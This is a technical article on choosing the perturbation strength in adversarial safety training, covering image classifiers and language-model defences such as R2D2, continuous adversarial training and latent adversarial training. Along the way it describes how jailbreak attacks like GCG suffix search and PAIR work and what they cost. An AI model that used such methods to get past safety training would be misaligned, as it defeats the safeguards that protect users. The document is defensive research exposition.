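# Choosing the perturbation strength in robust safety training when the strength of future attacks is unknown

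## What perturbation strength is and why it must be fixed in advance

Robust safety training is a family of methods for making an AI model behave safely even when someone deliberately interferes with it. The interference, called a perturbation, may be a string of odd characters at the end of a prompt, a change to the numbers inside the model, or further training that weakens the model's safety behaviour. During training, the developer produces such perturbations and teaches the model to behave safely despite them. To do this, the developer must set a limit on how large the perturbations can be. This limit is called the perturbation strength, and the developer has to choose it before knowing what attackers will do.

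### Training against the worst case

Most of these methods descend from adversarial training for image classifiers. Ordinary training uses examples as they come. Adversarial training uses the most damaging version of each example that a search can find within the limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as two nested problems, a form they trace back to the statistician Abraham Wald:

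$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)\right]$$

Here x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is the right answer for it. θ is the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, and L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The perturbation δ is added to the input. The double bars are a norm, which measures the size of δ, and the radius ε is the largest size allowed. The max is the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause for a given model, 𝔼 averages this loss over the training data D, and the min is taken over the weights to make that average as low as possible. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, describe ε as a budget that marks "the limits of the attacker's power".

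In their CIFAR10 experiments, Mądry and colleagues trained networks on small colour images whose values run from 0 to 255. They set ε = 8 and used the ℓ∞ norm, which measures only the largest single change, so the search may shift every value by up to 8. In each training step, the search starts from a random point within that limit. It then computes the direction in which the loss rises, moves every value by 2 in that direction, and pulls any value more than 8 from the original back to the limit. After seven such moves, the training program adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. A theorem by Danskin justifies this adjustment when the loss is smooth and the search finds the exact worst case. Neither condition holds for neural networks, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

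An attacker usually wants a language model to comply with a harmful request, so the inner search looks for the perturbation that makes a harmful answer most likely. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) split the usual loss into three terms. A "toward" term raises the probability of a refusal under the perturbation, an "away" term lowers the probability of the harmful answer, and a utility term trains on ordinary harmless conversations. Earlier researchers had found that without the utility term, the model could end up refusing every prompt.

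### Four places to perturb a language model

The most literal place to apply a perturbation is the prompt. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker can append a suffix of tokens chosen to overcome the model's refusal. The standard search for such suffixes is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which repeatedly swaps tokens for others that make a compliant answer more probable. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, introduced R2D2, a training method based on GCG. Strength at this level is a count of tokens. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses separate symbols for the suffix length in training (M_train) and in the attack (M_test), a practice that should be more common.

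*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) explains that perturbations are moved inside the model because searching over tokens takes a lot of compute. The first place to apply them is the input embedding, the list of numbers into which the model converts each token. Xhonneux and colleagues leave the tokens unchanged and shift each embedding by a distance of at most ε. *MixAT* (2025) defines its continuous attack the same way. Because embedding sizes vary between models, Xhonneux and colleagues express ε relative to the average size of a token embedding: 0.05 for Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, 0.075 for Zephyr-7B, and 0.1 for Gemma and Phi-3-Mini.

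Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs a model's hidden activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. A norm fits these less naturally than it fits pixels, because each neuron may have its own range of values. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) tests a rescaled distance that allows for this and reports no clear difference in results. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) perturbs four layers at once and uses a separate limit at each, chosen by trying several values.

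A latent ε is a training setting that happens to work, not an estimate of how strong attackers are. Casper and colleagues do not expect any attacker to reach the activations; they use the perturbation to stand in for failures that nobody has foreseen. Real text also cannot produce every activation pattern inside the radius. The University of Oxford project description *Enhancing safety alignment in LLMs via realistic latent adversarial training* argues that training against unreachable patterns wastes model capacity and reduces general ability.

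Finally, an attacker who holds the weights can change them, most simply by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples. Strength here usually means the number of fine-tuning steps. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and trains the model's safeguards to survive them.

### Size and search effort

The word "strength" covers two quantities that can vary independently: the largest perturbation allowed and the amount of search done within that limit. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR10 network that classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. With the limit, ε, fixed at 8, its accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty, so the extra search alone lowered accuracy by about ten points.

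Search effort also matters in training. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks at a large ε with a one-step search, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of perturbations that this search produces but showed no robustness against the multi-step attack. A developer could report the same ε for such a network as for a robust one, so anyone comparing two training strengths needs to know the search settings as well as the radius.

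This problem is manageable for images. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss levels off after a small number of steps and that restarts from 100,000 random points end at similar values, so once the search has run long enough, ε describes the attack fairly well. The problem is harder to manage for token search. *HarmBench* reports that GCG takes about 20 minutes on an A100 processor to produce one test case against a 7-billion-parameter model. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of suffixes from one batch to the next and improves each a little at a time. An attacker can search much longer at the same suffix length than the developer could during training, and will probably find a better suffix.

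For perturbations to the weights, the distinction nearly disappears, because the number of fine-tuning steps is already a measure of effort. It doesn't directly limit how far the weights move, since 500 steps at a high learning rate can move them much further than 500 at a low one. It was therefore sensible for Tamirisa and colleagues to vary the learning rate, optimiser and batch size across their 26 test attacks.

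### The order of moves

Tamirisa and colleagues specify that the defender acts first, building in a safeguard and releasing the model. The adversary then has unrestricted access to the weights and attacks them within reasonable limits on computing power. They give 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example. They exclude attackers who could spend a significant fraction of the original pre-training compute, because they reason that such attackers could train an unsafeguarded model of their own. This exclusion sets a very high upper limit on attack strength.

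The objective above follows this order only in part. The weights correctly come first and the worst δ for those weights second, but ε is a constant that the developer sets beforehand, and a real attacker doesn't have to stay within it. After an open release, the developer cannot take the weights back. A company that serves its model online can retrain and replace it, but whichever version is running on the day of an attack still has the training strength it was given months earlier.

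Attackers can also study a defence before attacking it. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 test by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks designed around 12 published defences succeeded more than 90% of the time. The original reports on those defences had given attack success rates near zero.

R(θ, ε) is the average worst-case loss of a model with weights θ at perturbation strength ε. R cannot fall as ε rises, because the larger set of perturbations contains the smaller one. A model with a low R at its training strength is therefore at least as safe against every weaker attack of the same kind, but training provides no such assurance against stronger ones. Under-protection occurs when an attack stronger than the training allowed for succeeds. Over-protection occurs when the attacks are weaker than the developer prepared for, so the model has given up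 usefulness for protection that no attack tested.

Setting ε very high can make a model useless. Mądry and colleagues point out that if an image's pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each by more than 0.5, the attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can identify. When they trained small networks against a strong adversary, the networks gave the same answer to every image. Language models can have similar problems. Tamirisa and colleagues note that overwriting a model's weights with noise would make it highly resistant to tampering but useless.

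Researchers track the two errors with separate measures. For under-protection the usual one is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that get the attacker what they wanted. *HarmBench* defines it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\ y\big)$$

where x_i is one of N test prompts, f_T(x_i) is the model's reply up to T tokens, and the classifier c returns 1 if the reply shows the harmful behaviour y and 0 if it does not. The choice of T alone could change the rate by up to 30% under older scoring methods, so *HarmBench* set it at 512. An ASR always belongs to one attack at one strength, and a low figure without that strength attached is hard to interpret.

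The opposite problem is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless queries, such as a request for a story, in the same grammatical style as *HarmBench*'s harmful ones. The model trained with R2D2 often refused them. Earlier tests missed this because they measured usefulness without the chat formatting applied to real users' messages. Using a different set of benign requests, Sheshadri and colleagues found that Llama2-7B-chat complied with 97.6% before any extra training and 93.8% after R2D2. The standard error was about 2 points over three runs, so some of that drop may be due to chance.

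### Why images had a convention and language models do not

Image researchers could mostly avoid guessing what attackers would do, because they based the perturbation limit on what people can see. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give "at most 8/255" per pixel as a typical rule from that period, which is the ε = 8 of the CIFAR10 experiments on a different scale. An altered photograph of a cat must still show a cat, because if someone swaps it for a photograph of a dog, "dog" is the right answer. Keeping the norm small is a rough way to ensure this. Rando and colleagues call this kind of robustness necessary but not sufficient, but the rule did at least allow researchers to put different defences through the same test.

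A harmful answer from a language model is harmful whatever the prompt looked like, so the attacker does not have to keep the prompt close to any original input. They can use role-play, gibberish suffixes or very long prompts, fine-tune the model, or delete some of its weights. The attacker's effort is measured in tokens, queries, examples or training steps, and none of these converts directly into a norm.

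The suffix attack adds new tokens to the prompt, while the embedding perturbations of Xhonneux and colleagues only shift the embeddings of tokens already there, so no value of ε makes the set of perturbations include the suffix attacks. The argument that a larger radius covers every smaller attack therefore does not apply, and experiments must establish whether embedding-level training protects against suffixes. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) derives, for simplified linear transformers, a bound on the error under prompt attacks that falls as the embedding radius grows. This suggests that a larger ε helps, but gives little basis for calculating the ε needed for a given number of suffix tokens.

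Ehghaghi and colleagues propose computing operations as a common unit for attacks on the prompt. Their results suggest that counting queries is a poor substitute. On one version of the Tulu3 8B model, with every attack capped at ten queries, GCG needed about 521 trillion operations per prompt on average to reach a 50% success rate. PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt, needed about 80 trillion, and a set of ready-made jailbreak templates needed about 41 trillion. Counting operations improves comparisons between attacks, but it measures only the attacker's computation, which does not determine what ε a developer should train with. It also does not count human ingenuity, which according to Rando and colleagues often produces the best attacks.

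Even on a common scale, a model may not have a single level of robustness. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. The PAIR attack succeeded less often on the safety-trained version (75%, compared with 98% on the original), but the GCG attack succeeded more often (67%, compared with 36%).

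## What a wrong guess costs

A model's accuracy under attack depends on both the training strength, ε_train, and the attack strength, ε_attack. Headline results often cover only the case where the two are equal, meaning the developer guessed correctly. Mądry and colleagues, for example, trained and tested their CIFAR10 network at ε = 8. Measuring how much accuracy is lost to a wrong guess requires testing the same trained model at many attack strengths.

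*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed plotting robustness as a function of ε. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) explains why a single point on that curve can mislead. It ranks five CIFAR10 classifiers at three attack strengths and gets different rankings. At a small ε, the classifier labelled AT is more robust than the one labelled KW, but at ε = 4/255 the order is reversed. All three strengths are within the range that published tests normally use (up to 10/255), so a researcher who reports only one of them can change which classifier appears most robust by choosing a different strength.

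### An example with seventeen features

A small example shows the whole pattern without simulation. Inputs come from two equally likely classes, +1 and −1, and each input has 17 independent features with variance 1. One strong feature has a mean of +1 in the first class and −1 in the second. The other sixteen are weak, with means of +0.3 and −0.3. An attacker can shift each feature by at most ε, the same ℓ∞ limit as in the image experiments.

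A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and chooses the class by the sign of the total. If w is the list of weights and μ the list of means, its accuracy under attack is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}\right)$$

Here w·μ is the average score in favour of the right class. ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so ε‖w‖₁ is the most an attacker can lower the score by pushing every feature the wrong way. ‖w‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, is the standard deviation of the score. Φ, the standard normal distribution function, converts the fraction (the "margin" from here on) into a probability.

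Training at ε means choosing the weights that maximize the margin at ε. The attack reduces each feature's useful mean from μ to μ − ε, and the best weights are proportional to max(μ − ε, 0), so a feature whose mean is no larger than ε gets no weight. Training at 0 gives the strong feature a weight of 1 and each weak feature a weight of 0.3. Training at 0.2 gives 0.8 and 0.1, and training at 0.3 gives 0.7 and 0.

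Take the classifier trained at 0.2 and attack it at 0.3. Its average score is 0.8 × 1 + 16 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 1.28. The attacker can remove 0.3 × 2.4 = 0.72, and the standard deviation is √0.8, or about 0.894. The margin is therefore 0.56/0.894 = 0.626, which gives an accuracy of 73.4%. The same calculation for the other cases gives this table:

| Training strength | No attack | Attack at 0.2 | Attack at 0.3 | Attack at 0.5 |
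|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.1% | 79.4% | 67.3% | 38.4% |
| 0.2 | 92.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% | 53.6% |
| 0.3 | 84.1% | 78.8% | 75.8% | 69.1% |

When the attack strength equals one of the three training strengths, the classifier trained at that strength does best. The classifier trained at 0 is the best of the three up to an attack strength of about 0.13, the one trained at 0.2 is best from there to about 0.26, and the one trained at 0.3 is best beyond that. Testing only at 0.2 would miss a 31-point difference at 0.5, because all three classifiers are within three points of each other at 0.2.

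### Why the weak features cause the trade-off

The strong feature alone classifies 84.1% of inputs correctly, while a single weak feature classifies only 61.8%. Together, the sixteen weak features reach 88.5% because their independent noise partly cancels, so training on unaltered data favors a classifier that relies on them.

If the sixteen weak features have equal weights, the attacker's shifts add up to sixteen times the shift in one feature, while the noise partly cancels and grows only fourfold. An attack of strength 0.3 reduces the weak features' means to zero. At 0.5, each weak feature has a mean of −0.2 and points to the wrong class on average, while the strong feature still has a mean of 0.5. The classifier trained at strength 0 still relies on all seventeen features, so it does worse than chance.

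*Adversarial Robustness Curves* shows the same contrast in a model from earlier work. A classifier that averages many weak features, each with mean η, is highly accurate but has little robustness once ε reaches 2η. A classifier that uses only one strong feature is less accurate but stays robust for any ε below 1.

Neural networks can develop the same dependence. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) model an image as a set of patches. A few patches contain a strong feature, such as a cat's ears, and many more contain a faint one, such as the texture of its fur. They prove that a two-layer convolutional network mainly learns the faint, numerous features under ordinary training, and that adversarial training suppresses these and reinforces the strong features. Their experiments on the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR10 and SVHN agree with the theory.

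### Why the two errors cost different amounts

For a fixed classifier, the margin is a straight line in the attack strength. It starts at w·μ/‖w‖₂ when there is no attack and falls by ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ for each unit of ε_attack. In the example the three lines are:

- trained at 0: 1.56 − 3.71 ε_attack
- trained at 0.2: 1.43 − 2.68 ε_attack
- trained at 0.3: 1.00 − 1.00 ε_attack

Over-protection lowers accuracy when there is no attack. A developer who trains at 0.3 and never meets an attack gets 84.1% accuracy instead of 94.1%, a loss of 10 points. Training at 0.5 or 0.8 would lose no more, because the classifier already uses only the strong feature at 0.3 and stays the same after that. Under-protection makes accuracy fall faster as attacks get stronger. A developer who trains at 0 and meets an attack at 0.5 gets 38.4% when 69.1% was possible, a loss of almost 31 points. At an attack strength of 0.6,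 the loss grows to about 40 points.

Training at 0.1 would lower accuracy on unattacked inputs only from 94.1% to 93.9%, and training at 0.2 lowers it to 92.4%. These losses are small because the weights learned at 0 are the best possible for unattacked inputs, so changing them slightly barely lowers accuracy, while it reduces the slope immediately. Going from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers accuracy by another 8 points because the classifier then stops using the weak features altogether.

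Erring on the high side is not always better, because over-protection lowers accuracy on every ordinary input, while under-protection matters only on inputs that someone attacks. If one input in five is attacked at strength 0.5, overall accuracy is 83.0% with training at 0, 84.6% at 0.2 and 81.1% at 0.3. These figures also treat all mistakes as equally bad, which is unlikely to be right for a language model, where a mistake can be either a harmful answer or an over-refusal.

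### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate the two kinds of loss exactly. Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where an attacker can push them across. Robust error, the share that is wrong under attack, is the sum:

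$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)=\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}}(f)+\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{bdy}}(f)$$

Only boundary error depends on the attack strength, so a robustness curve falls only because boundary error rises. At an attack strength of 0.3, the example classifier trained at 0 has a natural error of 5.9% and a boundary error of 26.8%. The one trained at 0.3 has a natural error of 15.9% and a boundary error of 8.3%. Training at the higher strength therefore raises natural error by 10 points and lowers boundary error by 18.5 points.

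The training method that Zhang and colleagues derive from this split, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\left\{\phi\big(f(X)Y\big)+\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\right\}$$

Here f(X) is the classifier's score for input X, Y is the correct label (+1 or −1), and φ is a loss that is small when its argument is large and positive. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered inputs. The second rewards giving the same answer at X as at the worst nearby point X′, whether or not that answer is correct. A smaller λ puts more weight on consistency relative to accuracy. In white-box tests, where the attacker can see the whole model, TRADES reached about 57% accuracy under attack, while the earlier defences Zhang and colleagues compared it with reached at most about 47%.

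λ does not remove the need to guess, since the second term still searches within a radius ε that the developer has to set. It does let the developer decide how much natural accuracy to pay for protection at that radius.

Zhang and colleagues also give a toy example of how severe the conflict can be. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between stripes of width ε. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no natural errors, but an attacker can push any input into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that labels every input positive has a natural error and a robust error of 50% each, and no classifier can have a lower robust error here.

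### The best attainable trade-off

A measured trade-off could be the result of a poor training method. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) rules this out by assuming infinite data and unlimited computation. The attacker in the paper changes the distribution of test inputs, and may move some inputs a long way and others hardly at all. The attack is limited by the 2-Wasserstein distance between the original and changed distributions, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance that inputs must move to turn one into the other.

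For each model θ, they compute the standard risk SR, its expected loss without an attacker, and the adversarial risk AR, its expected loss under the worst allowed shift. They then minimise λ·SR(θ) + AR(θ) for every λ ≥ 0. (This λ weights standard risk and is unrelated to the λ in TRADES.) The solutions form the Pareto curve, the set of models for which neither risk can fall without the other rising.

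For linear regression the adversarial risk has a simple form:

$$\mathrm{AR}(\theta)=\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{SR}(\theta)}+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2\right)^2$$

Large weights amplify the attacker's changes to the inputs. The model with the lowest standard risk uses the true weights, and the only way to reduce ε‖θ‖₂ is to shrink the weights below their true values, which makes ordinary predictions worse. As ε rises, the Pareto curve gets longer, and the best model without an attacker differs more from the best model with one. A wrong guess about ε therefore does more harm when the plausible attacks are strong.

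The harm from a wrong guess depends on how the attacker's limit is measured as well as on its size. For two Gaussian classes whose features are independent and have equal variance, Mehrabi and colleagues find that the trade-off disappears under a Euclidean (ℓ2) limit, because a single linear classifier has both the lowest standard risk and the lowest adversarial risk. The seventeen-feature example shows why for per-input attacks. An ℓ2 attacker can reduce the score by ε‖w‖₂, so every classifier's margin, which is the score divided by ‖w‖₂, shrinks by exactly ε. The weights learned at strength 0 therefore remain the best at every attack strength, and a wrong guess does no harm. The table shows harm from wrong guesses because an ℓ∞ attacker can shift all sixteen weak features by the full amount at the same time.

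### The conflict between gradients during training

Even where a good compromise exists, training may not find it. Many methods minimise a weighted average of the loss on unaltered inputs and the loss on attacked ones. Each loss has a gradient, which gives the direction in which the weights should move, and the two directions may disagree. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, measure the disagreement as

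$$\|g_c\|_2\,\|g_a\|_2\,\big(1-\cos(g_c,g_a)\big)$$

where g_c is the gradient on unaltered (clean) inputs and g_a is the gradient on attacked (adversarial) ones. The value is zero when the two point the same way and grows as they turn apart. Xue and colleagues prove that it cannot exceed a limit that grows with the square of the attack budget: on the order of ε² for ℓ2 attacks and d²ε² for ℓ∞ attacks on inputs with d dimensions.

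They tested this on a logistic regression that tells handwritten ones from twos, a task simple enough for the inner search to be exact. As they raised the budget from 0.05 to 0.3 in six steps, the conflict grew almost quadratically, and accuracy fell on both unaltered and attacked digits. Some of the fall on attacked digits would have happened anyway, because the test attack grew along with the training budget. The theorem gives only an upper limit, and a loose one for images. With 32 × 32 pixels, d² is over a million, so the formula shows how the limit grows but is of very little use for predicting how severe the conflict will be.

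Their method replaces the fixed average of the clean and adversarial gradients with a rule that depends on the angle between them. When the angle is too wide, the method adds enough of the clean gradient to the adversarial one to bring the angle down to a set limit. When the angle is narrow, it uses the clean gradient alone. On CIFAR10, this gave higher accuracy than the usual average on both unaltered and attacked images. If changing the update rule can improve both, some of the accuracy that developers lose at a high training strength is lost to the training procedure rather than to protection itself.

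### Exact results for unequal radii

Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, give an exact solution for linear classifiers trained on limited data at one perturbation strength and attacked at another. The solution applies when there are very many features and training examples, with a fixed ratio α of examples to features.

Their first result is that, if all features are of one type, the choice of training strength stops mattering as data become plentiful. The error under attack differs from that of ordinary training by less than a constant divided by α. In the seventeen-feature example, the choice also has no effect if all the means are equal and ε stays below the mean, because subtracting the same ε from equal means leaves equal weights and therefore the same classifier.

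Once features differ in how easily an attacker can exploit them, the training strength matters even with unlimited data. What happens then depends on which features the attack targets:

- If the attack targets features that are irrelevant to the label, a high enough training strength cancels it completely. Boundary error falls to zero, and error under attack equals natural error.
- If the attack targets features that carry the label, a single training strength gives the lowest error under attack, and both lower and higher values do worse.

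In the second case, Tanner and colleagues recommend choosing the perturbation strength by cross-validation, which means trying several values and testing each on held-out data. This works only if the held-out attacks are as strong as the real ones will be, and the developer doesn't know how strong those will be. They also checked whether tuning an ordinary penalty on large weights could replace tuning the perturbation strength, and found that performance still depended on the strength used in training.

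Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, also keep the training radius separate from the attack radius, and they add a useful distinction. A consistent attack changes the model's answer without changing the evidence for the true label. An inconsistent attack changes the evidence too, as if someone altered a photograph of a cat until it looked a little more like a dog. For a linear model, a consistent attack can use only the part of the learned weights that is perpendicular to the true weights, written ŵ⊥. With Gaussian inputs of covariance Σ and an ℓ2 limit, the probability that such an attack exists for a given input is

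$$2\,\Phi\left(\frac{\varepsilon\,\|\hat w_\perp\|_2}{\sqrt{\hat w^{\top}\Sigma\,\hat w}}\right)-1$$

The formula gives zero if the model has learned the true weights exactly. In the main setting studied by Vilucchio and colleagues, the model never does so with finite data, so some inputs remain open to consistent attacks whatever the training method. The misalignment shrinks as data increase, and when they tuned both the training radius and the weight penalty, every error they measured fell with more data.

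In the seventeen-feature example, the classifier trained at perturbation strength 0 has already learned the true weights, because the calculation used the true class means. No consistent attack on it exists. Every successful attack moves the input towards the other class, and collecting more examples would not change any figure in the table.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a similar result for simplified relatives of language models that learn to classify from examples supplied as context. With infinite data, training at any ε above zero leaves the error on unattacked inputs higher than the best possible by a constant amount, which may depend on ε, the number of dimensions, the class means and the covariance. The only exception is when the robust classifier is also the best classifier for unattacked inputs.

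### The CIFAR-10 test of a larger training radius

Gowal, Qin and colleagues at DeepMind (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, tested the effect of training at a slightly larger radius than the one used for testing. They trained networks at 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 times the usual 8/255 and attacked all of them at 8/255. They did this once with the CIFAR-10 training set alone and once with 500,000 additional images labelled by an ordinary classifier.

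| Training radius | Unattacked, CIFAR-10 only | Attacked, CIFAR-10 only | Unattacked, extra images | Attacked, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| 8.8/255 | 82.13% | 51.65% | 90.16% | 58.72% |
| 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% | 89.39% | 58.77% |

Training at 1.2 times the test radius raised accuracy under attack by about one point without the extra images and by 0.36 points with them. It lowered accuracy on unattacked images by 1.25 and 1.54 points, respectively. Gowal and colleagues call the improvement marginal, and part of it may be chance. The figures for 8/255 are averages over ten training runs, in which accuracy under attack varied by about 0.25 points. For the other radii, they trained two networks and kept the one that did better on validation data, which slightly favours the larger radii.

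In the seventeen-feature example, the best training strength always equals the attack strength, but the example assumes perfect knowledge of the classes and an exact inner search. Real training has neither, and a network that is robust at 8/255 on its training images may be less robust on new ones. Training at a larger radius could make up for that shortfall, which may be why it helped. TRADES did not benefit in the same way, possibly because it already manages the trade-off directly.

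This experiment provides little evidence about large mismatches between training radius and attack strength. The training radius is at most 20% too large, and the experiment tests the networks at only one attack strength, which gives one point on each robustness curve. The results therefore don't show how the three networks would compare at 4/255 or 16/255.

### When more data or a larger model helps

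The extra images mattered much more than the radius did. At a training radius of 8/255, they raised accuracy by 7.6 points under attack and by 6.1 points on unattacked images. Because both accuracies rose, at least part of the apparent trade-off between them on CIFAR-10 came from a shortage of data. The new images had to be relevant, however. In a separate comparison, going from 200,000 to 500,000 images raised accuracy under attack by 1.8 points, but a further increase to a million, which brought in less typical images, lowered it by 0.2 points.

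Larger networks also helped. Gowal and colleagues combined a 267-million-parameter network with TRADES and several other improvements and reached 57.2% accuracy under attack without extra images and 65.9% with them. Size may help because a robust classifier has to keep its decision boundary away from the whole region around each training example. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that this may require a more complicated boundary than ordinary classification does. A model too small to represent such a boundary will show a trade-off that a larger one might avoid.

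Larger networks have limited benefits, though. When Mehrabi and colleagues widened a two-layer network with random first-layer weights from 250 to 1,000 units, both risks fell at every point on the Pareto curve. But the curve did not get shorter, and lowering one risk still meant raising the other. Vilucchio and colleagues modeled networks with more parameters than the data require. Over a moderate range, extra parameters reduced the total error under consistent attacks but slightly increased the share of correct answers that such attacks could overturn. In the extreme limit both trends reversed, and no single model size was best for every amount of data.

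The trade-off between accuracy and robustness is inherent in the task when an allowed perturbation changes the evidence for the right answer, as in Zhang and colleagues' stripes and the seventeen-feature example. When the classes are much further apart than ε, a classifier that is both accurate and robust can exist, and the problem is to find it. In Li and Li's patch model, which has this kind of separation, the robust solution fits the data as well as the fragile one, but ordinary training produces the fragile one. They cite evidence that real image classes are also separated by much more than the usual attack radius. This suggests that, at those radii, much of the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 could in principle be avoided.

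The same reasoning applies to a language model trained with perturbed embeddings. If the radius is large enough to turn the representation of a harmless request into that of a harmful one, no model can answer the first and refuse the second throughout that radius, and adding data or parameters will not help. At a smaller radius, the model may lose usefulness only because the training data contain too few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A developer could check by adding such requests and training again at the same radius. If usefulness recovers and the attack success rate stays down, the radius did not cause the loss.

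## Perturbing the embeddings and activations of language models

Researchers who perturb a language model's embeddings or activations have no standard radius like the 8/255 rule for images, so each group has had to find a workable one by experiment. The two main methods are continuous adversarial training, which perturbs the input embeddings, and LAT, which perturbs the hidden activations.

### Continuous adversarial training, step by step

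Xhonneux and colleagues start from a set of harmful requests. Each request x comes with a harmful answer ŷ, which the inner search tries to produce, and a refusal, which the model should give instead. The refusal is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The search repeatedly updates the perturbation of the request's embeddings:

$$\delta^{t+1}=\delta^{t}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla\log f(\hat y\mid x+\delta^{t})\big)$$

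Here f(ŷ | x + δ) is the probability the model gives to the harmful answer. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which this probability rises, "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each component, and α is the step size. After ten updates, training adjusts the model's weights. The search is "targeted" because it looks for a perturbation that produces one particular answer, whereas the search Mądry and colleagues used on images accepts any wrong answer.

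The ℓ2 limit ε applies to each token's embedding separately, so the same ε allows a stronger perturbation of a longer request. The total movement across n tokens can reach √n·ε, which is twice as large for 100 tokens as for 25.

The loss has the "toward", "away" and utility terms described earlier, with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and training uses seven harmless conversations for every harmful request. The away term rewards the model for lowering the log-probability of the harmful answer, which can fall without limit, so this term can outweigh the others. In preliminary runs where that happened, the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set cut-offs for the away and toward terms, beyond which each term has almost no further effect. This suggests that badly balanced losses can make a model useless whatever the radius.

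They call this method CAT. A second version, CAPO, needs no harmless conversations. It trains the model to raise the log-probability of the refusal, relative to that of the harmful answer, by 1/(2β) over the original model. A smaller β therefore requires a larger change, so CAPO has two settings that act like a training strength, ε and β.

Both versions need far less compute than R2D2. Their inner search takes 20 passes through the model for each example, compared with 2,570 for R2D2's suffix search. Over a whole training run, R2D2 needed about 300 times as many passes as CAPO and about 700 times as many as CAT. It is therefore practical to train with either version at several radii and compare the results, which would take a very large amount of compute with R2D2.

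### What the sweep over radii showed

The radii in the first section, from 0.05 to 0.1 of the average embedding size, come from the main text of Xhonneux and colleagues. For CAT on Gemma and Phi-3-Mini, the main text gives 0.1 but their list of settings gives 0.3, so anyone reproducing the method on those two models faces a threefold uncertainty about the training strength. None of these values comes from an estimate of attack strength. Xhonneux and colleagues treat ε as one of many settings to tune, and expect better tuning alone to improve the results considerably.

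They did run one sweep, training seven Gemma models with CAPO at values of ε between 0.00125 and 0.3 and values of β between 0 and 0.5. They measured usefulness by the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and robustness by the GCG loss, which is high when the suffix search fails to make the harmful answer likely. The models ranged from highly robust but useless to slightly more useful than the original but less robust. At one end of the range of ε, the GCG loss was about 14.9 and the MMLU score was 0. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so that model had stopped giving usable answers. At the other end, the GCG loss was near 0 and the MMLU score was about 39%, the same as before training.

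The paper's main text says that a larger ε makes models more robust and less useful, but its appendix describes the same plot the other way round. A separate experiment supports the main text. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran the same training on Gemma without the perturbation (ε = 0), GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points, or one test prompt in 40. It fell by 52.5 points with the perturbation. Refusal examples alone did almost nothing, so nearly all the protection must have come from the perturbation. However, seven models across two settings are too few to locate the ε at which usefulness starts to collapse.

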